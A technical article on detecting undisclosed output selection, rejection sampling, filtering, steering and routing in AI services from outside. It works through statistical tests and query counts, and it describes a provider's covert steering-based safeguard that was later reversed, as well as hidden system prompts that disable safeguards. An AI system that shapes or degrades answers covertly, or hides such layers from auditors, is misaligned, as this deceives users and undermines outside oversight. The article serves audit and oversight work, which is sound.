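# Detecting hidden rejection sampling and output selection in AI services from outside

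## What can sit between the model and the user, and what an auditor can see

In a commercial AI service, the software around the language model also shapes the text a user receives. It can have the model write several answers and return only one, or discard an answer that fails a check and either request another or send a refusal instead. These practices are called output selection. In rejection sampling, one form of output selection, the service keeps drawing answers until one passes. Many providers do this openly, but a provider can also do it without telling anyone, and outsiders can then examine only the replies. An auditor here is anyone outside the company, such as a researcher, regulator or customer, who sends requests and reads the replies to find out whether they came straight from the model.

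### From prompt to reply

When a user asks a model to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", the service first splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, for example 0.80 for Canberra, 0.15 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne. To sample an answer, the service picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

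Most services can change the token probabilities before each pick. A temperature setting T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. T = 1 changes nothing, but at T = 0.5 Canberra's probability rises to about 0.96 and Sydney's falls to 0.03. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, this removes Melbourne and rescales Canberra and Sydney to 0.84 and 0.16. OpenAI's *Create completion* documents an API (the interface through which programs send requests) that lets users set the temperature from 0 to 2 and top-p from 0 to 1.

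The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base distribution gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt when the model runs alone at its stated settings. The definition includes the settings because truncation and rescaling can change the raw model's distribution. For this reason, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw distribution from the one that sampling settings produce. An auditor who does not know the temperature therefore does not know the base distribution, which causes much of the difficulty of auditing.

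The service can send the answer once it is complete or stream it piece by piece as the model produces it. Some services also report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens. For example, Canberra's probability of 0.80 becomes −0.22, and Sydney's 0.15 becomes −1.90.

### What each layer does to the text

In the simplest service, the model generates one answer and the user receives it. An output-selection layer is any step after generation that determines which generated answer, if any, the user receives.

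In best-of-n sampling, the service draws n complete answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the service returns the highest-scoring answer and discards the rest. The scorer may be a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer), a classifier, or a simple rule, such as preferring the shortest answer.

In rejection sampling, the service draws an answer, checks it with the scorer, and returns it if it passes. Otherwise, the service discards the answer and draws again. Some prompts might never yield a passing answer, so a working system needs a limit. A retry loop is rejection sampling with a cap on attempts and a fallback, such as a refusal, if they all fail. If half of a model's answers to a prompt pass and the cap is three, the user receives the fallback in one request out of eight, after the service has discarded three finished answers.

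Real systems combine these. Hariri and colleagues describe a pattern from program synthesis in which the system generates a batch of candidates, keeps those that pass a programmatic check, ranks them by a learned score or by likelihood, and uses a declared fallback if none pass. They also cover majority voting, where the system extracts a final answer from each draft and returns the most common one.

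A content filter is a component outside the model that blocks, cuts off or replaces a prompt or an answer. If it blocks the prompt, the model produces nothing. If it blocks a finished answer, the service discards that answer and usually shows a notice. If it acts while the answer is streaming, the user may be left with only part of the answer.

Steering happens earlier, while the model is generating its answer. The service changes the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) or its token probabilities, so the text that the unsteered model would have written never exists and there is nothing to discard. OpenAI offers users a mild form of steering through a parameter that adds a bias between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token. Secretly rewriting the prompt also leaves no rejected draft.

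Routing means sending the request to a different model from the one the user named. When the service routes before generation, the named model never produces an answer. When it routes after a failed check, it runs a retry loop with a different model on the second attempt.

### Cases that providers document themselves

OpenAI already offers a form of output selection. Its older completions interface, which serves models such as davinci-002, has a parameter called `best_of` that makes the server generate up to 20 completions and return the one with the highest log-probability per token. This is best-of-n sampling, with the model's own confidence as the score. OpenAI warns customers that the parameter can quickly use up their token quota. These requests can't be streamed because the server can't choose a completion until all of them are finished.

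Companies now sell the extra computation as a feature in newer products. Google offered Gemini 3 Deep Think to its Ultra subscribers as a mode that uses "advanced parallel reasoning" to explore several hypotheses at once. OpenAI has a pro mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models that "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer" and bills for the tokens used in that work. Aggregating could mean picking one draft, taking a vote, or writing a new answer from several drafts. Customers know about the extra work, but they don't know how it becomes a single reply.

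Content filters usually leave a label. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, an inappropriate prompt produces an API error, and an answer that the filter has trimmed has the finish reason `content_filter`, which OpenAI also uses. Google Cloud has separate labels for safety flags, unauthorized citations, blocklisted terms, prohibited content and sensitive personal information. If a filter blocks a streamed answer there, the content field comes back empty. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons an answer can end. One of them, `refusal`, arrives as a normal successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

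Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, combined several layers in one product. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, published that day, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explained that automated checks ran on every request and blocked three kinds: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarized thinking. For the cybersecurity and biology requests, Anthropic offered a fallback to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, as do a narrow set of requests about building frontier language models. Offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user, while API customers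 get a refusal unless they have asked for a fallback.

The API version is effectively a retry loop. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a customer can list up to three substitute models, which the service tries in order, returning the last refusal if they all refuse. If the first model has already streamed part of an answer, the substitute continues from that part. Without streaming, the service drops the partial text and the substitute starts over without receiving it. For about an hour after a fallback, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the substitute. The content of those turns doesn't show this, so the customer has to check the model field or the usage record.

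Fable 5 also launched with a layer that Anthropic meant users not to notice. It covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing accelerator chips. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the system card, the safety document published with a release. According to the card, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would not switch the user to another model. The methods included prompt modification, steering vectors (directions that the service adds to the model's activations) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of weights. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that a user could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer and never know. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, and argued that enforcing its terms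 this way avoided accelerating the actors most willing to violate them. Researchers objected within hours to the paragraph, which was deep in a 319-page document. Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible.

This case involved steering and similar methods, so it was not strictly output selection, because the provider did not discard finished answers. It is still the best documented example of a provider altering answers without telling the user, and people learned of it by reading about it rather than by testing the service. At 0.03%, about one request in 3,300 would have triggered the safeguard. An auditor who sent a thousand prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic would have had about a three-in-four chance of never triggering it. An auditor who already suspected the topic and asked only about pretraining pipelines would have been much more likely to encounter it.

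"Hidden" here means undisclosed and doesn't imply wrongdoing. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for urgent audits of opaque services but accepts that providers have sensible reasons to conceal intermediate work. Raw reasoning traces are long and full of false starts, publishing them would help competitors copy the system, and concealment lets engineers change the back end without disturbing customers.

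### Why an auditor cares

A test run through an API measures everything behind the API. Hariri and colleagues argue that the object under evaluation is the whole inference system, meaning the model weights, prompt, sampling settings, selection rule, verifier, budget and stopping rule. Suppose an evaluator sends a thousand dangerous questions to a service and gets a thousand refusals. The service refused them all, but the model may have answered every question before a filter caught the answers. In that case, the score will not carry over to another company that serves the same weights without the filter. Capability scores have the same problem, since a service that returns the best of sixteen attempts can appear to use a better model than it does.

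These layers also make results harder to reproduce. Hariri and colleagues distinguish exact replay, which means getting the same output again, from distributional reproducibility, which means getting answers in the same proportions. OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at exact replay, through a seed parameter, and returns a fingerprint of the backend configuration so that customers can watch for changes. But a layer can change while the model's name stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier after rewriting the rules for which content it should allow. Biology benchmark results from July and September would both be labeled "Claude Fable 5", but a difference between them could come entirely from the classifier.

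Customers also have money at stake. Sun and colleagues found 25 to 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every visible answer token on four OpenAI models, so customers were already paying mostly for text they could not see. Charges for discarded drafts would be just as hard to check.

Undisclosed shaping of content is the most serious of these concerns and has the least evidence. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, a response to the Fable episode by the research organization Forethought, begins by noting that AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave and train the models toward them. Under Claude's constitution, for example, the model should be open about any way in which it is failing to help. The covert safeguard plausibly pushed Claude the opposite way without any change to its training targets. Forethought argues that a company could use the same method to make an honest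 model less honest on sensitive questions, or to make an impartial one favor a particular government, political party or person, and could quickly reverse the change. Forethought gives no examples of this happening. The Fable case does show that the machinery exists and that a leading company was prepared to use it without disclosure for a purpose it thought good.

Forethought proposes "system specs" that would bind the whole deployment as well as the model, and pledges against undisclosed interventions, with third-party verification to follow later. If nobody can check a pledge, its credibility rests mostly on the company's reputation, as Forethought more or less concedes when it calls the protection "rather weak". Outside tests are one way to make such pledges more credible.

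### Four levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on what comes back with the reply.

An auditor has the least information when they can see only text, which is roughly what a person typing into a chat window sees. They can repeat a prompt hundreds of times, vary the wording, count the refusals and compare the spread of answers across topics. Sun and colleagues stress how much model behavior varies between runs of the same prompt, and an auditor with only text has to find any trace of selection within that variation.

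An auditor can also measure timing, which requires only a clock. The useful measurements are the time to first token (the delay between sending a request and receiving the first visible piece of the answer), the gaps between later pieces, and the total time. Hidden work takes extra time unless the provider runs it in parallel, and the provider can mask that time by delaying every response. Anthropic confirms that in its own system, when a model declines before producing any output and a substitute takes over, the wait for the first byte includes the declined attempt.

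An auditor may also see metadata, including finish reasons, token counts, the name of the model that answered and, most valuable of all, log-probabilities. Google Cloud documents an interface that can return per-token log-probabilities, their average over the answer, and safety ratings. OpenAI's completions interface reports the log-probability of each sampled token and up to five of the most likely alternatives. Access to log-probabilities is shrinking for frontier models, though. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so an auditor of those two models can neither read the probabilities nor set the temperature. A more basic weakness is that all metadata except the auditor's own timing measurements comes from the provider. If the provider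 is honest, a usage record that lists every attempt settles whether it discarded any outputs, but otherwise the record proves little.

With black-box access, the auditor sees everything that leaves the server, namely text, timing and metadata, but nothing inside it. If a service claims to run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss, the auditor still cannot see inside the server, but can download a copy of the model and sample its base distribution directly for comparison. Such a copy is called a reference model, as is a separate endpoint of the claimed model that the auditor trusts. Hariri and colleagues note that numerical settings and other implementation details can shift results even when prompts and methods stay fixed, so an honest host may not match the auditor's copy exactly. Outsiders cannot run their own copy of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, because they do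 not have the weights.

### Is something there, what is it, and how strong is it?

An audit can succeed at one of these questions and fail at the other two, so it helps to ask them separately.

An auditor can detect a layer between the model and the user by comparing the replies with what the model alone would have produced. A difference can have an innocent cause. For example, a temperature of 0.7 where the auditor assumed 1.0 will make answers less varied, and so will a scorer that always picks the most typical of four drafts.

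Identifying the layer between the model and the user takes more evidence than detecting that one exists. If a service's answers are all unusually polite, the provider may be returning the politest of several drafts, rejecting rude ones, steering the model's activations, or adding a line about manners to every prompt. These methods could all produce much the same text, but they differ in how much they cost to run, whether the provider holds discarded drafts that an investigator could ask to see, and what traces they leave in timing and metadata.

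The measure of strength depends on the layer. For best-of-n, it is n; for rejection sampling, it is the share of drafts that the check rejects; for steering, it is the distance that the answers move; and for a filter or a router, it is the share of requests it catches. Describing a layer that acts only on some requests takes two numbers, how often it acts and how much it changes the answers when it does. Anthropic's 0.03% figure for Fable 5's covert safeguard measured how often it acted. An auditor would have to estimate how much worse the affected answers became from the answers themselves.

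## How selection changes the answers, and how many queries it takes to notice

An auditor who knew the base distribution and the scorer could calculate exactly how often a service that selects its outputs returns each answer. Real auditors usually know neither, but the calculation still gives a lower bound on the number of queries an audit needs and shows which prompts and measurements are worth using.

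### What best-of-n does to each answer's probability

Suppose a service draws n answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. For any answer y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, F(y) − F⁻(y) is y's base probability.

The service returns something no better than y only when all n drafts are no better than y, which happens with probability F(y)^n. By the same reasoning, it returns something strictly worse than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. Subtracting one from the other leaves the probability that it returns y itself:

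F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. We can apply it to the model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 80% of the time, Sydney 15% and Melbourne 5%. If the service draws four completions and returns the shortest, it returns Melbourne, the longest name, only when all four are Melbourne, which happens about six times in a million. Canberra's probability falls to 0.85⁴ − 0.05⁴, or 52%, and the probability of Sydney, a wrong answer, more than triples to 48%.

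Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. The service can return y only if at least one of the n drafts is y, which has a probability of at most n times y's base probability. Sydney becomes 3.2 times as likely here, under the limit of 4. There is no similar limit on how much less likely an answer can become, as Melbourne's sharp drop shows. An answer that the model alone gives once in a million tries will still be very rare under best-of-4, so an auditor learns more by watching for common answers that have become rare.

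The selected answer depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the selected answer unchanged. An auditor who wants to imitate a hidden scorer therefore needs to reproduce only its ranking, not its scale.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) describe two variants of best-of-n in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*. In best-of-Poisson, n varies randomly between requests, but the service still returns the highest-scoring draft, so only the order of the scores matters. In soft best-of-n, the service picks one of the n drafts at random, with better odds for higher-scoring drafts, so the scale of the scores matters too. Soft selection with n = 16 can leave a smaller trace than strict selection with n = 4, so an outside estimate of n really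 measures how strongly the service selects.

### How much evidence one answer carries

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the service's distribution has moved from the base distribution. For each answer the service might return, divide its probability under the service by its base probability and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the service returns, in units called nats.

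An auditor who knew the distributions of answers with and without selection could multiply together the probability ratios for each answer. The KL divergence is the average amount each answer adds to the logarithm of that product. Evidence of 20 to 1 in favor of selection requires a total of about 3.0 nats.

For best-of-n, many papers have used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. At those rates, the ideal auditor needs about five answers to reach 20 to 1 against a best-of-4 service, and about two against best-of-16.

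Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far below it. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers, and the scorer rates one higher. As n grows, the service returns the higher-rated answer almost every time, but that only doubles the answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps rising without limit. Extra drafts help the scorer only when they contain new answers, and a model with two answers soon runs out. The formula also overestimates the divergence in the Australian example, where the true value is 0.33 nats, about half of what the formula gives.

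The formula is accurate when drafts almost never repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that it overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no answer has a base probability above δ. For n = 16 and an essay prompt where no exact wording is more than one-in-a-million likely, the error is below 0.0005 nats. But in tests with Google's open-weight model Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible answers, scores vary continuously, and every answer has a different score.

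Mroueh also bounded the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of answers. For best-of-4 it is at most 0.47. Someone who sees a single answer, and initially considers selection as likely as not, can therefore guess correctly whether selection occurred at most 74% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of the scorer.

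An auditor who knew the scorer could also estimate n. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer beats a fresh answer drawn without selection at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the scorer's own ranking, counting ties as half a win. When answers rarely repeat, the win rate is close to that limit, so a rate of 80% suggests n = 4 and 94% suggests n = 16.

Selection is easier to detect with open-ended prompts, because a question with one overwhelmingly likely answer gives the scorer little to choose between. But an auditor can estimate an answer's probability by counting only if the answer is short enough to recur, and will probably never see the same essay twice. For long answers, the auditor has to measure some property of the text, such as its length, and look for a shift.

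### Rejection sampling and retry loops

Let a be the pass rate, the probability that a single draft passes the check. Rejection sampling with no cap on the number of drafts returns each passing answer with its base probability divided by a, and never returns a failing one. If 80% of drafts pass, every passing answer becomes 1.25 times as likely. Passing answers keep the same relative proportions, whereas best-of-n favors higher-scoring answers throughout the ranking.

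Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat. They show that its KL divergence is log(1/a) and that it takes 1/a drafts per request on average, where a is the fraction of drafts that pass the check. If half of all drafts fail, the divergence is 0.69 nats and the service generates two drafts per request. If only 5% fail, the divergence is 0.05 nats and the service generates about 1.05 drafts per request. A filter that rejects few drafts is therefore hard to detect from the text of ordinary answers.

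Suppose a retry loop stops after m attempts and each draft passes with probability a. All m drafts fail with probability (1 − a)^m, and the user then receives the fallback. Passing answers share the remaining probability, so each has its base probability multiplied by (1 − (1 − a)^m)/a. With a pass rate of 20% and a cap of five attempts, the fallback appears in 33% of requests and each passing answer becomes 3.4 times as likely, compared with 5 times if there were no cap. That factor of 3.4 is also the average number of drafts the service generates per request.

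If 95% of outputs pass the check and the service stops after three attempts, the fallback appears only once in 8,000 requests on average. Counting refusals would be a poor way to detect that loop unless the auditor could find prompts whose outputs fail the check much more often.

Best-of-n with a pass/fail scorer and random tie-breaking returns each passing answer exactly as often as a retry loop capped at n attempts. But when every draft fails, best-of-n returns one of the failed drafts, while the retry loop sends its fallback.

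### Waiting for an answer that never comes

Suppose the model alone would give a certain answer 5% of the time, and the service always rejects it. If the service instead returned every answer unfiltered, the chance of never seeing that answer in k independent draws would be 0.95^k. This first drops below 5% at k = 59, where it is 4.8%.

Fifty-nine draws without the answer are enough to reject the hypothesis of honest service at the usual 5% level. The test's false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a service without the layer, is 4.8%. Its power, the probability that it flags a service with the layer, is 100%, because a service that always rejects the answer never returns it. Rarer answers need proportionally more draws, with 299 for a base probability of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

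The calculation assumes that the auditor chose which answer to look for before sampling. If a prompt has twenty equally likely answers, on average about one of them will be missing from 59 draws by chance, so a missing answer that the auditor only looks for afterwards is weak evidence of selection.

It also assumes that the auditor knows the 5% base probability. An auditor who has to estimate it by sampling a reference model needs more data, because the comparison is now between two samples. If the samples are the same size and the service never gives the answer, the reference model has to give it at least five times for a one-sided exact test to reach the 5% significance level. An 80% chance of that takes about 134 draws from each, which is more than twice as many queries to the service as when the base probability is known.

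### Looking for a shift in the text

For longer answers, the auditor measures a feature of each answer and compares its average on the two sides. How far selection moves that average depends on n and on how closely the feature correlates with the hidden score.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of four independent draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of sixteen is 1.77 above it. If the feature is linearly related to the score, with correlation ρ across different answers to the same prompt, best-of-4 shifts the feature's average by 1.03ρ standard deviations. A feature that correlates with the score at 0.2 therefore shifts by only 0.21 standard deviations.

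The standard formula for comparing two averages, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, requires about 15.7/d² answers from each side, where d is the shift in standard deviations. The number 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, allowing for a shift in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the power. Rounded, the answers required from each side are:

| Correlation ρ between feature and score | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
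|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1,230 | 370 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 4,930 | 1,480 | 500 |

Not knowing the scorer increases the number of answers an auditor needs far more than any other factor in this table. To detect best-of-4, an auditor who can compute the score needs 15 answers per side, while one who has only a feature correlated with it at 0.2 needs 370, about 25 times as many. Increasing the provider's drafts from 4 to 16 reduces the number of answers needed only by about a factor of three. If the provider selects by a secret rule unrelated to anything the auditor can measure, ρ is zero and the auditor cannot detect the selection with any number of answers.

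Sometimes the auditor knows the score used for selection. OpenAI's `best_of` parameter, for example, ranks completions by log-probability per token. An auditor who suspected a service of secretly doing the same, and who could obtain log-probabilities, could test for it using the same score, so ρ would be 1.

The normal distribution is an approximation. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) found that the reward scores of sampled answers looked like a mixture of several bell curves. On a math problem, for instance, correct and incorrect solutions might form separate groups, and selection would then mostly change how many answers come from each. They also show, under assumptions they call strong, that best-of-n roughly multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential function of its score. Retraining the model could produce the same pattern.

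A layer that acts on only some requests is much harder to find. If it acts on a random tenth of them, the average shift is a tenth as large and the auditor needs a hundred times as many answers, or 37,000 per side instead of 370. If the layer reacts to a particular topic, sending prompts about that topic reduces the number of answers needed far more than any refinement of the statistics.

### Which features to measure

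Selection can make answers better or worse. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) drew increasing numbers of answers to grade-school math problems and used a public reward model to choose among them. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, because larger samples were more likely to include wrong answers that the reward model scored too highly. A service that selects from many drafts could therefore return worse answers than the model alone, so an auditor who tests quality should look for a shift in either direction.

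Length is the easiest feature to measure, though probably not a strong one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation between score and length ran from −0.06 to +0.17, with an average size of 0.10. At those correlations, detecting best-of-4 selection from length would take roughly 500 to 4,000 answers per side. On math problems, four of the five correlations were no larger than 0.03, which would require more than 16,000 per side.

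In the same study, the average correlation between length and reward rises to 0.32 when researchers pool answers to different prompts. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an audit, because best-of-n chooses only among answers to the same prompt. Planning with 0.32 would suggest about 150 answers per side, a tenth of what the auditor would need.

Format may give a stronger signal than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and had preference models choose between versions. The models chose the version with more list-like structure 89.5% of the time, and the longer version 60.1% of the time. A yes-or-no flag for list formatting is enough to measure structure. Across all five features, which also included jargon, flattery and vagueness, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's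 choices and −0.12 with people's. These figures come from deliberately exaggerated pairs. Ordinary drafts differ less, so they will probably show weaker correlations.

Hedging is worth testing because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%. Agreement with the user is also worth testing. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. An auditor can test for this by stating a mistaken opinion in the prompts and counting how often the service agrees.

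*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' scores for single words with how positive or negative the words were. Positive words scored higher when the prompt asked for the best or greatest thing, and negative words scored higher when it asked for the worst. If an auditor mixed both kinds of prompts when measuring sentiment, the two effects could cancel out.

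A reward model's score is also a feature, and it combines many others. An auditor can run a public reward model on both sets of answers and compare the average scores. If its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the hidden scorer's, 60 answers per side are enough to detect best-of-4. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) measured how similarly pairs of public reward models rank answers, and an auditor can run the same check. If the rankings differ, the auditor can't safely use any of those models in place of the hidden scorer.

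A service may be selecting outputs even if their length doesn't change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's preference for length tends to shift its bias to other features, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. Providers know about length bias and may well have corrected for it, which is a good reason to test several features.

### Paying for many tests and many prompts

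Testing ten independent features at the 5% level gives an honest service a 40% chance of failing at least one test. Holm's method keeps that chance to at most 5%, so it suits an accusation. It sorts the p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the service is honest. With ten features, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and suits a first search for leads, because it limits only the expected share of false findings among the features it flags. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

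With ten features, correcting at Holm's strictest threshold raises the requirement at ρ = 0.2 from 370 to about 630 answers per side. Relying on a single feature that turns out to correlate at 0.1 would raise it to 1,480. The auditor can also measure all ten features on the same answers, so a wide search makes sense. Alternatively, the auditor can search freely in one batch and then test only the most promising feature on a fresh one.

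These counts are for repeated draws from one prompt, so the result applies only to that prompt. Using many prompts supports a broader conclusion but adds noise, because some prompts get longer answers than others. If the variance in length between prompts is three times the variance within them, an auditor who compares only the two overall averages needs four times as many answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends sending both sides the same prompts and analyzing the difference on each one, which removes the variation the two sides share.

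Several answers to one prompt also don't count as independent evidence about prompts in general. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors half their correct size, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would flag an honest service about a third of the time. The same paper runs the whole test on two samples from the same model to check whether it reports a difference when none exists. Any auditor with a reference model can do the same.

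## Comparing the service with a trusted copy of the model

Researchers have published several tests that compare a service's answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the open-weight model the service claims to run. They designed these tests to catch providers that swap in a cheaper or altered model, and nobody appears to have tried one on a service that draws several drafts and returns the best. An auditor can adapt the tests to detect this kind of selection, but without changes, the test least affected by ordinary differences between honest providers is probably also the least likely to detect it.

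### Setting up the comparison

The reference model should be the exact release that the provider names, at the numerical precision it advertises. Many providers quantize the weights, storing them in fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes the answers.

The copy also has to receive the same text as the service's model. Chat software wraps every prompt in a template that marks where the user's message starts and ends, and a different template can change the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the number of prompt tokens that each service reported with their own count. For Llama 3.1, the standard template inserted the current date and the counts disagreed, so they used the older Llama 3 template, which matched. By October 2024 one provider, Together, had switched to the template with the date, so a reference copy that was right for its service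 in August would have been wrong by then.

For a closed model, the nearest thing to a trusted copy is the developer's own endpoint, which an auditor can use to check a reseller. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by asking both endpoints to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colors, and comparing how often each option comes up. An audit takes 250 requests to the reseller and costs at most five cents. But the comparison can detect only what the reseller has added. If the developer itself returns the best of four drafts, an honest reseller's outputs will match the developer's, and the audit won't reveal the selection.

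The auditor next fixes the prompts and settings, and should request a temperature explicitly. Some services ignore the requested temperature. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) checked for this in TokenRhythm Technologies' study of the API-TAIL test. They sent 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 and looked for a difference in the first 16 tokens.

Answer length matters more when testing for output selection than for model substitution. Published audits often cut answers off at 30 or 50 tokens to save money. A service that ranks drafts would then be ranking fragments, which might differ little in score, so an auditor looking for selection should let the answers finish.

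After collecting the answers, the auditor reduces the comparison to one number, the test statistic, and needs a threshold for it. The simplest way to set it is to run the test thousands of times on pairs of batches that both come from the reference model, and take the value that the statistic exceeds in only 5% of those runs.

The auditor should report the test's power along with the verdict, because even a test that never flags anything has no false alarms. A finding of no difference is informative only if the auditor can also state how likely the test was to detect selection, for example that it would have caught best-of-4 sampling with a particular reward model 80% of the time.

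### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues audit a service by testing whether two samples of answers could have come from the same distribution. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on a measure of how similar two answers are. They use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which the answers have the same token. For example, "The capital is Canberra" and "The city is Canberra" agree at three of four positions.

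The test computes the average similarity between pairs of answers from the service, adds the average for pairs from the reference, and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. If the two sources are the same, mixed pairs are as similar as the others and the result is close to zero. An auditor who can't collect many fresh reference answers can set the test's threshold by shuffling the source labels on the answers already collected and recomputing the statistic, though this usually reduces the test's power.

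The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models in simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt from each side and at most 50 tokens per answer. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each audit. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon Bedrock.

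Some of the gaps were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers were also less varied than the reference model's, and several continuations of one prompt named the same publisher and year. The test can't show whether a low temperature or a hidden scorer was responsible, and the audit didn't investigate further.

Counting matches position by position makes the test fragile, because one extra character at the start of an answer shifts everything after it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, where the MMD test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, and when they restored it, the flag rate fell to 21%.

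### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, and the prompts can be ordinary user requests, which makes the audit harder for a provider to recognize. The auditor draws repeated samples only from the reference model.

For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy, then uses the local copy to score every answer. For each token in an answer, the auditor records its rank among the copy's predictions for that position. The score is the average natural logarithm of those ranks. If the copy ranks Canberra first and Sydney second, Canberra would add log 1, or 0, and Sydney would add log 2, or 0.69. A high score means the answer contains many tokens the model did not rank first.

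The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones, breaking ties at random. If 30 local answers score lower, it is at the 30th percentile. When the service runs the same model in the same way, every percentile is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten answers should land in each tenth of the range. To measure the departure from that even spread, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n prompts and the percentiles r sorted from smallest to largest, it is

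1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Each term compares a sorted percentile with the place it would occupy if the spread were perfectly even.

The test did well at detecting hidden system prompts meant to disable a model's safeguards. Its power, averaged over shares of affected requests from 0% to 100%, was between 0.86 and 0.90. For models quantized to 4 bits, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, and for 8 bits it was mostly close to zero. On live services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another.

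### Many honest ways to serve one model

Both tests check whether the service matches one reference. But honest providers choose different temperatures and truncation limits, and some add a default system prompt or a penalty on words that the answer has already used. They often document none of this. The hypothesis of honest service is therefore a composite null, meaning that it covers a set of configurations, and an auditor should reject it only if the answers fit none of them.

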